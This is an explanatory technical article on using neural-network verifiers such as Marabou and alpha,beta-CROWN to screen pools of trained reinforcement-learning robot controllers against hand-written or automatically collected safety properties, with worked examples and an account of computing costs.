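# Using neural-network verifiers to choose among trained reinforcement-learning controllers

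## Policies, candidate pools and verification queries

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment (usually a simulated one) and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part it adjusts is a neural network. Researchers have trained such networks to drive robots, control how fast computers send data over the Internet, and schedule jobs in computing clusters.

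Training involves a lot of chance, so an engineer who runs it fifty times gets fifty different controllers. Several may score about equally well in simulation, but only one can go into the robot. One way to choose is to use a neural-network verifier, a program that determines whether a statement about a network's output holds for every input in a given region, including inputs that never came up in simulation. The engineer can run the verifier on each candidate, discard those in which it finds a fault, and compare the rest.

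### What a policy computes

At every time step the agent receives an observation, which is a list of numbers, and carries out an action. The policy, or controller, is the function that maps observations to actions. A small wheeled robot might observe the distance to the nearest obstacle in several directions, plus the direction and distance of its target, and choose among the actions FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. The neural network that implements the policy then has one output per action, and the robot carries out the action with the highest output. Some training algorithms produce policies that pick actions at random, with probabilities given by the network. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained policies of this kind and then treated them as deterministic for verification.

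Training aims at a high return, the sum of the rewards over time. Most algorithms work with a discounted version:

R = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over all randomness in the policy and the environment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. A simpler measure, the simulated return, is enough for comparing finished policies. It is the total reward in an episode, averaged over a number of simulated episodes. Where the task has a clear goal, the success rate (the share of episodes in which the agent reaches it) serves the same purpose.

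The networks themselves are simple in construction. Each node in a hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and replaces the result by 0 if it is negative. This last operation, max(0, x), bears the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Amir and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 5x₂ + 1)

h₂ = max(0, −4x₁ + x₂ − 2)

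y = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input (2, 3), the two sums are 20 and −7. The ReLU keeps the 20 and turns the −7 into 0, so the output is 40. A trained policy differs from this network only in that it has more nodes and layers and an algorithm found its weights. Such networks are hard to reason about because the input determines whether each hidden node passes on its sum or outputs 0.

### Why one recipe gives many policies

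Training starts from random weights, and the agent chooses its actions partly at random. A single number, the random seed, determines all these random draws. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, isolated the seed's effect using a simulator they had built to have no other sources of randomness. They trained a policy for a hovering task with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm), five times with the same seed and five times with different seeds, keeping everything else the same. The five runs with the same seed produced networks with identical parameters. With different seeds, no two networks were identical, and their final returns averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27.

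This result comes from one task and ten runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and a second algorithm, SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 seeds for each task, and found wide differences between runs with identical settings. On one of the tasks, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the PPO runs failed. They measured average return over the whole of training, so a low score can reflect slow learning as well as a bad end result. Even so, their findings leave little doubt that an engineer can learn rather little from a single run about what the training recipe can produce.

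A candidate pool is a set of trained policies for one task, from which an engineer will choose one to put into service. The engineer can produce candidates by varying the seed, by using several training algorithms, or by saving the network at several points in training and treating each saved version (a checkpoint) as a separate policy. Amir and colleagues used all three methods to obtain their pool of 780 robot navigation policies.

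A low return identifies a failed training run, but it is harder to choose among policies that score alike. Every policy in Amir and colleagues' pool had reached a success rate of at least 96% during training, so at face value, they write, "there was no reason to favor one over the other". The usual practice is to take the policy with the highest simulated return anyway, but an average over episodes reveals little about rare situations. A fault that shows in one episode out of a thousand lowers the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and a test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing it. Running more episodes helps only if the simulator produces the situation. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021) that testing can expose flaws but cannot establish that there are none.

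*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) offers fairly direct evidence that policies can behave alike in the simulator and differently elsewhere. The researchers trained networks from different seeds to imitate one expert policy, then used a model checker, a program that works through all reachable states of a formally described environment, to select networks whose behaviour was exactly the same. These networks still differed in which input features they relied on. When the environment changed, combinations of several networks could perform better than individual members, which would be impossible if the networks gave the same output for every input. The study used imitation of a fixed data set instead of reinforcement learning, and environments small enough to enumerate, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it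 is for a robot.

### The verification query

A verifier takes three things: a network N, a precondition P that limits the inputs, and a postcondition Q on the outputs. It then settles one question:

Is there an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold?

If such an x exists, the verifier returns SAT (satisfiable) along with one example. If none exists, it returns UNSAT. The query may also end undecided, because the verifier ran out of time or memory or because its method was too coarse.

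When the wheeled robot has an obstacle close ahead and free space on both sides, it must not choose FORWARD. Here P specifies that the distance reading straight ahead is small, the other readings are large, and the robot has not yet reached its target. Q specifies that the output for FORWARD is higher than the outputs for LEFT and RIGHT, so it describes the collision the engineer wants to rule out. UNSAT means that no combination of readings within P makes the policy drive into the obstacle. SAT means that at least one does, and the verifier returns those readings as a counterexample, which the engineer can reproduce in the simulator or on the real robot.

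The engineer writes the negation of the wanted behaviour as Q, then uses the verifier to search for an input in the region that satisfies Q. The property is a claim about every input in the region, and nobody can check infinitely many inputs one at a time. But the claim is true exactly when no input violates it, and a program can search for a violation.

The toy network shows both outcomes. Suppose its output should always stay below 7. With no restriction on the inputs and Q set to y ≥ 7, the answer is SAT because the input (0, 2) gives h₁ = 11, h₂ = 0 and y = 22. Now let P confine both inputs to values between 0 and 0.2. Then h₁ is at most 0.4 + 1 + 1 = 2.4 and h₂ cannot be negative, so y is at most 4.8 and the answer is UNSAT. This arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of sampling could do.

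A SAT answer shows that the region contains at least one bad input, but not how many there are or how often the robot will meet one.

Sources differ on whether the postcondition describes unwanted or wanted behaviour, so a reader has to check which convention each one uses. Amir and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues use it for unwanted behaviour. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses it for wanted behaviour. One of its examples requires the function f(x) = x to output at least 1 for inputs within 0.1 of 1, and gives 0.99 as a counterexample. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses both conventions. It defines the postcondition as the unsafe outputs, but in its example of a robot with an obstacle ahead, the postcondition is "LEFT or RIGHT scores higher than FORWARD", which is the safe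 outcome. A solver given that postcondition unchanged would return SAT for a policy that correctly turns away.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property that it reports as holding does hold. It is complete if, with enough time, it decides every query correctly. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, say that a complete method never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only when one exists. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead treats the requirement that counterexamples be genuine as part of soundness.

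Incomplete methods use approximation because it is fast. In the toy network, when x₁ is 0 and x₂ ranges from 3 to 4, both hidden nodes are active and the output is 9x₂ + 4, which has a maximum of 40. A quick method might bound each hidden node separately, giving h₁ ≤ 21 and h₂ ≥ 1, and therefore y ≤ 2 × 21 − 1 = 41. This bound is correct but loose, because h₁ reaches its maximum and h₂ its minimum at different inputs. If the property requires y to stay below 40.5, it holds, but the quick method cannot confirm it.

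The two defects have very different consequences for someone choosing a policy. An incomplete verifier may fail to certify a good candidate, whereas an unsound one may certify a candidate that has the fault. Soundness is also more fragile in practice than its definition suggests. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that some verification methods depend on sophisticated solvers whose heuristics can break soundness. A complete verifier is guaranteed to answer in finite time, but it may not finish within the time limit engineers set, which leaves the query undecided.

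### The procedure, and where it came from

The engineer first trains a pool of policies, varying the seed and perhaps the algorithm and the length of training, and drops those whose simulated return or success rate is too low. The engineer then lists situations and the actions that would be wrong in them, writing each property as a precondition and a postcondition. The verifier runs every query on every remaining candidate, and the engineer discards those with violations. If several survive, the engineer ranks them by some further measure, such as how close to an obstacle the policy will still drive forward safely, and tests the finalist in the simulator and on the real machine before it goes into service. Screening by return saves computer time and also removes useless policies that could pass verification, such as one that satisfies the obstacle property by never choosing FORWARD.

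Neural-network verifiers existed before they were used to choose among controllers. Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs directly. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU nodes, and proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means in practice that the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows exponentially with the size of the network. The 45 networks were all parts of one system, and the researchers used the verifier to check the networks' advice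 rather than to choose among them.

Policies add a complication because each action changes what the agent observes next. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues addressed this with whiRL, a tool that combines network verification with model checking and can reason about several decisions in a row. They applied it to learned controllers for Internet congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling, and found violations of some basic requirements. They suggest responding to a counterexample by training for longer or on more data, adding the counterexample to the training data, or overriding the policy by hand in such circumstances. They do not suggest replacing the policy with another from the same training process.

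In 2022, Amir and colleagues ran the same queries on a whole pool of robot policies and used the results to choose among them. They describe their study as the first to show that verification can filter out poor reinforcement-learning policies for real robots. Marzari's doctoral thesis of February 2026, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, lists "post-training verification for model selection" among the uses of verification in reinforcement learning. In a 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues rate checks on single decisions as the most mature part of the field and report that there are still no standard benchmarks for behaviour over many steps.

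## Writing the properties that candidates are checked against

An engineer starts with a goal such as "do not hit things", but a verifier accepts only numerical limits. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) treats a precise description of the wanted behaviour as the starting point of every formal method, because "as desired" can mean many things. For a robot, the engineer has to decide which sensor readings mean that a collision is near, which action is wrong there, and how strongly the network must prefer that action before it counts as a fault. Each decision affects which candidates pass.

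### The forward-collision query

Amir and colleagues worked with a Turtlebot 3, a research robot that measures roughly 14 by 18 cm. It senses obstacles with a lidar, which measures distances by laser. The policy receives seven lidar readings, taken 30° apart across the half circle in front of the robot, with a maximum range of one metre. A reading of 0.185 therefore means 185 mm. Two further inputs give the direction and the distance of the target, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The precondition of the forward-collision query sets a range for each of the nine inputs:

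| Input | Meaning | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | distance straight ahead | 0.135 to 0.185 | an obstacle is too close for a step forward |
| x₀, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅, x₆ | distances in the other six directions | 0.2 to 1 | the robot has room to turn away |
| x₇ | direction of the target | 0 to 1 | the target may lie anywhere |
| x₈ | distance of the target | 0.2 to 1 | the robot has not yet arrived |

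The three outputs y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the scores for FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT. The postcondition describes the mistake:

y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂

The numbers come from the robot's body and movements. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so the body keeps every obstacle at least 135 mm from it, and smaller readings cannot occur. One FORWARD action moves the robot 5 cm, so an obstacle 185 mm ahead ends up at 135 mm, against the body. Amir and colleagues give 185 mm as the shortest distance at which the robot can step forward and still avoid a collision when it rotates. According to them, a policy that violates the property collides within two steps.

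The lower limit of 0.2 on the other readings gives the robot enough space for any of its actions. Without it, the verifier could return a counterexample in which the robot is boxed in on all sides, where no action is good and FORWARD is hardly a fault. The limit on the target's distance excludes cases in which the robot has almost reached it. The target's direction is unrestricted, so the property must hold even when the target is directly behind the obstacle and the policy has the most to gain from driving forward.

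Two companion queries cover obstacles slightly off to one side, which the robot is wide enough to hit if it drives straight on. In the left-collision query, the beam 30° to the left (x₂) takes the narrow range from 0.135 to 0.185, and x₃ takes the wide range instead. The right-collision query does the same with x₄.

None of these queries constrains how one lidar reading relates to another. Amir and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the robot has no map and may meet any arrangement of obstacles, so they count every combination of readings as possible.

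### Why "reaches the target" became "does not turn on the spot forever"

A robot can avoid every collision without ever reaching its target, so the natural second property is that it eventually gets there. This is much harder to check than whether it avoids collisions. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time, has separate operators for "always" and "eventually". Manganaris and colleagues illustrate both with an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied and must at some point visit the break room. A short recording can prove that the robot entered the conference room while it was occupied, but no finite recording can prove that it will never visit the break room, because it might still go there later.

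Without a map, the engineer also cannot write down how one observation follows from the last when the Turtlebot drives forward, because its next readings depend on obstacles that its current readings may not show. Amir and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property, that the robot does not keep turning on the spot forever. They could check this over a few steps because they treated the policies as deterministic. If such a policy turns a few times and returns to an observation it has already had, it will repeat the same turns forever.

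To check several decisions at once, the engineer puts one copy of the network into the query for each step. The copies share the same weights, but each has its own inputs and outputs. Constraints tie the inputs of each copy to those of the copy before it. Without them, obstacles could appear and vanish between steps, and many of the verifier's counterexamples would describe situations that cannot happen.

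The sliding window makes these constraints simple. Each turn rotates the robot by 30°, which is also the angle between neighbouring lidar beams. After a turn to the right, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. If the readings from left to right were

l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇

then after the turn they are

l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇, l₈

and only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same, because the robot has not moved. The target's direction shifts by 1/12, since 30° is a twelfth of a full circle.

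The two angles match by design. The Turtlebot's lidar can scan the full circle, and Amir and colleagues picked beams that suited the turning angle. They note that robots with other angles also get into such loops, so the choice makes the loops easier to find but does not cause them.

The alternating-loop query uses two copies of the network. RIGHT must have the highest score in the first copy, and LEFT in the second. After both turns, the robot faces its original direction and repeats the cycle. All lidar readings must be at least 0.2, so the robot always has somewhere to go. Together the copies have 18 inputs, but the links between them leave only ten free: eight lidar distances, plus the direction and distance of the target.

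The full-turn queries need twelve copies, because twelve turns of 30° make a circle. One query requires LEFT to have the highest score in all twelve copies, and the other requires the same of RIGHT. Once the links close the circle, the 108 inputs depend on 14 free numbers: one distance for each of the twelve directions, and the target's direction and distance at the start. This shrinks the space that the verifier has to search, but it still has to handle twelve copies of the network, with 32 hidden nodes per copy and 384 in all.

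Two-step and twelve-step patterns together cover every way the robot can turn on the spot forever. While the robot stays in place, its observation depends only on which of twelve directions it faces, and a deterministic policy always makes the same turn from a given direction. If the robot turns right and then left, it is back in the direction from which it turned right, so it alternates forever. If it never reverses, it turns full circle every twelve steps. Patterns such as left, left, right, right therefore cannot occur.

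The queries do not cover loops that include a step forward, so a robot could circle an obstacle for hours without reaching its target and violate none of the three loop properties. Ruling out such behaviour over unlimited time requires a model of the robot's surroundings and different proof methods.

### The slack margin

In the postconditions above, an action wins if it leads by any amount at all. Amir and colleagues looked only for clearer violations, which they describe as common practice. They required the unwanted action to lead by more than a slack margin γ, which for the forward collision means:

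y₀ > y₁ + γ and y₀ > y₂ + γ

A single value of γ would have treated the candidates unequally, because they came from three training algorithms whose networks produce outputs on different scales. DDQN (double deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action. In this task, those estimates probably lie close together because the robot can undo a wrong turn while losing little reward. Reinforce and PPO train a network whose outputs usually become probabilities through an exponential formula, and those outputs can lie far apart.

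To find comparable margins, Amir and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each algorithm and recorded about 4,000 decisions. For every decision they measured how far the highest output was ahead of the second highest. They set γ at the 75th percentile, the value that exceeds three quarters of these leads. For queries with several steps they divided it by the number of steps, to make up for the constraints that each step adds. This gives the following margins:

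| Algorithm | One step | Two steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.0035 |
| Reinforce | 1.904 | 0.952 | 0.159 |
| PPO | 4.821 | 2.41 | 0.402 |

If PPO's margin of 4.821 had been applied to the whole pool, hardly any DDQN policy could have failed, even if it drove badly. DDQN's margin of 0.042 would have been a much stricter test for the PPO policies than for the DDQN policies.

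With the margin, an UNSAT answer excludes only violations in which the unwanted action leads by more than γ. The robot uses no margin, so even the smallest lead decides what it does. When γ is set at the 75th percentile, three quarters of the sampled decisions had leads smaller than γ. A policy could therefore drive at the obstacle with a lead as large as those in most of its ordinary decisions, and the query would still return UNSAT.

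Verdicts also depend on the scale of a network's outputs, which doesn't affect what the robot does. Halving all the weights and constants in the output layer halves every lead but changes no decision, so a candidate that failed before may now pass. Amir and colleagues set one margin per algorithm, so among the policies from one algorithm, those with smaller outputs had an easier test.

With the margin γ, a SAT answer indicates a clear fault rather than a near tie that a slight change in the network might reverse, and the comparison between algorithms is fairer. But an engineer who wants a guarantee about the robot's actual decisions has to run the queries again with γ = 0, at least on the remaining candidates.

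### VNN-LIB, the common format for queries

Most verifiers read queries in a shared text format called VNN-LIB, and many use it to compete in VNN-COMP, a yearly contest. The query file contains the constraints, and the network is stored separately in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks. The engineer can therefore write each property once and check every candidate policy from the same algorithm by changing only the network file.

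Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format works well for checks on single decisions but poorly for multi-step properties, because it assumes one network that runs once. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe the usual workaround, which is to merge copies of the network, one for each step, into one large network before verification. They object that the solver can then no longer use what it has worked out about one copy on the others. The merged file also differs from the one that runs on the robot.

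Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It allows several networks in one query, and an "equal-to" line marks one as a copy of another. The core of the alternating-loop query could look like this, without the input ranges, the target's direction, the slack margin and four of the six links between lidar readings:

```
(declare-network now
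  (declare-input X real [9])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network next
  (equal-to now)
  (declare-input U real [9])
  (declare-output V real [3]))

(assert (== U[0] X[1]))
(assert (== U[5] X[6]))
(assert (== U[8] X[8]))
(assert (> Y[2] Y[0]))
(assert (> Y[2] Y[1]))
(assert (> V[1] V[0]))
(assert (> V[1] V[2]))
```

X and Y are the inputs and outputs at the first step, and U and V are the inputs and outputs at the second. The first two assertions encode the sliding window, and the third keeps the target at the same distance. The last four require the network to choose RIGHT at the first step and LEFT at the second.

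Computers run networks with rounded numbers, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact, so rounding errors can make a proof unsound. Version 1.0 had no way to state which arithmetic the engineer expected. Roy and colleagues explain that in version 2.0 the engineer either writes "real", which explicitly accepts the risk of rounding errors, or names the number format to ask for a proof about the rounded arithmetic.

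The new version also has an "isomorphic-to" line for networks with the same structure but different weights. Many candidate pools consist of such networks, so a single query can compare two candidates. Verifiers need an update before they can read the new version. Daggitt planned to send a team of students in early 2026 to offer help with the updates.

Even with a good format, engineers find raw queries hard to write and read. According to the documentation of Vehicle, a language for stating properties at a higher level, many verifiers cannot handle "or", so one property often has to be split into several queries in ways that are not obvious. The collision property is a mild example, with separate queries for obstacles ahead, to the left and to the right. Vehicle generates the queries from the engineer's statement and uses the verdicts to determine whether the original property holds.

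### Where the properties come from

Most properties in selection studies are rules that engineers wrote by hand. Amir and colleagues derived theirs from the robot's size and step length, and the colonoscopy study in Marzari's thesis used brightness limits that keep the endoscope from steering into the bowel wall. Such rules require inputs with a physical meaning. An engineer can express "an obstacle is 150 mm ahead" as a limit on a lidar reading, but can't express "a pedestrian is ahead" as a simple set of limits on the pixels of a camera image.

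In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe a method that needs less physical calculation. The engineer takes one observation in which the right action is obvious, lets every input vary by a small amount to allow for sensor noise, and requires the policy to avoid the unsafe action across that range. The property is easy to write but covers only observations close to the chosen one.

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had a program collect the properties during training. They observed that earlier studies had made do with three to five hand-written rules, and that nobody can list every unsafe situation for a robot among moving obstacles, let alone for one with many joints. Their method, CROP, uses the collisions that happen in training anyway:

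1. When the robot collides, the program looks up the observation just before the collision and the action that caused it.
2. It builds a small box around that observation, with a range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ for each input xᵢ. The new property forbids the action anywhere in the box.
3. It compares the new property with those it has already stored for the same action. Two properties count as different if, for at least one input, one of the ranges lies in a danger zone (for example, readings from 0 to 0.09) and the two ranges are more than a threshold apart. The researchers used a threshold of 0.1.
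4. It stores a property that differs from the existing ones, and merges similar ones by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each input.

Merging keeps the list short, but the merged box also contains observations between and around the original ones, in which the robot never collided. Some of these may be harmless, so a candidate could fail for a safe action. An engineer who uses such a list should therefore check the counterexamples before discarding a policy.

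CROP used its properties to train policies rather than to choose among them. The program tested 10,000 random points to estimate how often the policy violated the properties, then subtracted a penalty from the reward. It also emptied the list of properties at the start of every episode, so training left no complete list. To screen a pool of candidates, an engineer would have to keep the properties from all the runs and give them to a verifier. Marzari's thesis continues this work and includes a longer article from 2025, *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It presents automatic collection as a way to rely less on "brittle, hand-designed specifications".

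### Is selection only as good as the list?

A verifier checks only the properties the engineer wrote down. If those properties don't cover a situation, a policy that fails there can pass every query, and calling it "verified" may give people too much confidence in it.

The collision queries show how easily this happens. Suppose the Turtlebot squarely faces a flat wall 150 mm away. The two beams 30° to either side meet the wall at 150/cos 30°, or about 173 mm. The forward-collision query covers only cases in which these two readings are at least 200 mm, and the left and right queries cover only cases in which the front reading is at least 200 mm, so none of the three applies. The same is true of any flat wall closer than about 173 mm that the robot faces squarely. The robot can easily get this close, since no query forbids a 5 cm step forward from 200 mm away. A policy could therefore pass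 all three collision checks and still drive into a wall.

A fourth query would close this gap by allowing short readings on all three front beams and requiring free space on the outer four. But the gap appeared in properties that specialists had worked out carefully for a simple robot with nine inputs. Longer lists for more complicated machines will have gaps that are harder to spot.

The 2023 study offers some evidence that a short list of properties can mislead, because policies with similar results on the list behaved very differently elsewhere. Marzari and colleagues trained one group of policies with penalties based on five hand-written properties, and another with CROP. They then verified both groups on five such hand-written properties. With moving obstacles, the violation rates added up to 1.83% for the group trained on the hand-written list and 1.66% for the CROP group. In an environment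 new to both groups, the average collision cost was 84.9 for the hand-written list and 1.8 for CROP. Collisions did not end an episode in the training environments, and if the same was true in the new one, a few robots stuck against obstacles could account for much of the difference. The study also tested ways of training policies rather than ways of choosing among them.

The objection applies much more to passes than to failures. If the verifier finds a sensor reading at which a candidate drives into an obstacle, the candidate has that fault, however many other situations the list omits. Discarding it is justified as long as the reading can occur in reality, and Amir and colleagues confirmed on the physical robot that policies which failed their queries did misbehave. An incomplete list leaves too many candidates in the pool, which is a reason to test the survivors further.

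When a candidate crashes in simulation or on the real robot, the engineer can turn the crash into a new property, much as CROP does, add it to the list, and check the whole pool against it. The check then shows which other policies share the fault, including those that never met the situation in any test. One variant of the method needs no written properties and instead compares the candidates' outputs with each other.

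Simulated return also has gaps, but people can at least inspect a list of properties. Anyone who knows the robot can read the ranges in the forward-collision query, do the trigonometry for a flat wall, and find what is missing before the robot drives.

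## How a verifier answers the queries, and what a whole pool costs

Each hidden node in a ReLU network is either active, so that it passes on its sum, or inactive, so that it outputs 0. For any fixed combination of active and inactive nodes, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can quickly decide whether some input violates the property. But N hidden nodes allow up to 2ᴺ combinations. That is up to 4.3 billion for one copy of the Turtlebot policy, which has 32 hidden nodes, and up to a 116-digit number for the full-turn query, which has 384. A verifier is practical only if it can rule out most of these combinations without examining each one.

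A small example is enough to follow the two main methods. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove this from the two ReLU nodes.

### Constraint solving with case splits

Reluplex and its successor Marabou turn the query into a list of constraints. Each hidden node gets one variable for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. In the example, these are b₁ = x and b₂ = −x before, and a₁ and a₂ after, with y = a₁ + a₂. The solver adds the unwanted behaviour, y > 1.5, and looks for values that satisfy everything:

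1. It leaves out the ReLU conditions for the moment and keeps only linear constraints, such as a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ b₁ and a₁ ≤ 1. One solution is x = 0, a₁ = a₂ = 0.8 and y = 1.6.
2. It checks this solution against the ReLUs. At x = 0 both nodes should output 0, so the network can't produce these values. The solver tries to repair the solution by changing the values at one node until they fit together.
3. If repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into two cases. For x ≥ 0, the first node is active and the second inactive, so y = x, which is at most 1 and contradicts y > 1.5. For x ≤ 0, y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases fail, so the answer is UNSAT.

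If the solver finds values that also satisfy the ReLUs, it has a counterexample and stops with SAT.

The order of the splits greatly affects how many the solver needs. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives the example of the network y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, where the query is whether y can be −0.5 or less. Suppose the solver splits on the first node and takes the inactive case. Then x₁ is at most 0, and since x₂ is at least 0, the second node must also be inactive. The output is therefore 0, which is above −0.5, so the solver can close this case without another split. If the solver starts with the inactive case of the second node instead, this establishes only that x₁ ≤ x₂, and the first node could still be active or inactive.

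Solvers normally choose splits by a fixed rule. Swisa and Katz trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose them in Marabou, which cut average verification time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting. One of their two test sets is much like a candidate pool, with four properties checked on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks (the aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex). The agent trained on about 5% of these 180 queries, or nine, so it must have chosen splits for most of the networks without having trained on them. Training took about two hours, so it saves time overall only if the pool is large or its queries are slow.

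### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The other method calculates a range for the output instead of searching for one input. In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation does not account for the fact that the two nodes never reach 1 at the same x. The verifier therefore splits the input range at x = 0. On the right half, ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1. On the left half, ReLU(x) is 0, so y is again at most 1, which proves the property.

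Such a calculation gives an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce in the region and possibly others. There are three possible results:

- The set lies clear of the unsafe outputs. No input in the region violates the property.
- The set lies wholly inside the unsafe outputs. Every input in the region violates the property, and any of them will do as a counterexample.
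- The set overlaps the unsafe outputs. The verifier can't tell yet, so it splits the region and calculates new bounds for each part.

This repeated splitting is called branch and bound. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as the case in which the set lies wholly inside the unsafe outputs. Read literally, this definition misses a policy that fails in only part of the region, unless the verifier keeps splitting until the set for some part lies wholly inside the unsafe outputs. Many tools also test individual inputs, since one real violation is enough to answer the query.

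Tighter bounds mean fewer splits. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, tracks how each node depends on the input instead of reducing it to a plain range. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) never rises above −0.5x + 0.5. The two lines sum to 1, so this method proves the example without any split. For lower bounds, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 never rises above ReLU(x), and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

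Linear bounds can still be too loose. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build hard test cases from pairs of nodes that receive the same signal with different constants. A small version is

d = ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5)

with s between −1 and 1. The first term is never smaller than the second, so d is never negative. But a verifier that bounds the two nodes separately can do no better than d ≥ −0.125, even with the best slope. One split at s = 0.5 removes the problem. Below it, the second node outputs 0 and d can't be negative. Above it, both nodes are active and d is exactly 1. α,β-CROWN includes the conditions from such splits in its bounds with adjustable weights, which are the β in its name.

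The robot's forward-collision query also tends to need splits. A violation requires FORWARD to outscore both LEFT and RIGHT at the same input. A good policy never lets this happen, but it turns left for some readings in the region and right for others, so FORWARD may outscore LEFT at some inputs and RIGHT at others. If the verifier bounds the two score differences separately, even perfect bounds would then overlap the unsafe outputs until it divides the region.

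Modern tools mix the two methods. Marabou tightens bounds before it splits, and α,β-CROWN hands some small networks to an exact solver. NeuralSAT uses bounds together with a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of active and inactive nodes leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records it and skips every later case that contains it.

### Why the number of splits can explode

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete. A set of test queries in VNN-COMP, SAT ReLU, shows where the difficulty comes from. Each query encodes a logic puzzle, in which the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", holds. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter. Its first output reaches 1 if the choices solve the puzzle, and its second output is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. This second check needs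 only a few nodes. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that looks for an input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 is therefore solving the puzzle. Every known method for solving such puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case.

But the worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular query is. Four of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 SAT ReLU queries, which had up to 100 propositional variables. When a verifier checks a typical property of a controller, many hidden nodes stay active or inactive over the whole region, so it never has to split on them.

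Splitting the inputs instead of the nodes is effective only when there are few inputs. If a verifier has to halve the range of every input three times, two inputs produce 64 boxes, but nine produce 134 million. PyRAT, another bound-propagation tool, splits inputs for small networks and nodes for larger ones. Properties over several steps are even harder to verify, because each step adds a copy of the network. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) compares this to verifying a much larger network.

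### The cost of a pool

The total computing time for a pool is

candidates × properties × average time per query

With 100 policies and the robot's six properties, there are 600 queries, which take 20 minutes at two seconds each. A few queries that don't finish can add hours to this. In tests on image classifiers reported in the competition, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 5% of 60,000 queries. If 5% of the 600 queries did the same, the total would rise to more than eight and a half hours, and those 30 queries would account for 96% of it. An engineer can save much of this time by first running every query with a limit of a few seconds, then returning to the unfinished ones only for candidates still under consideration.

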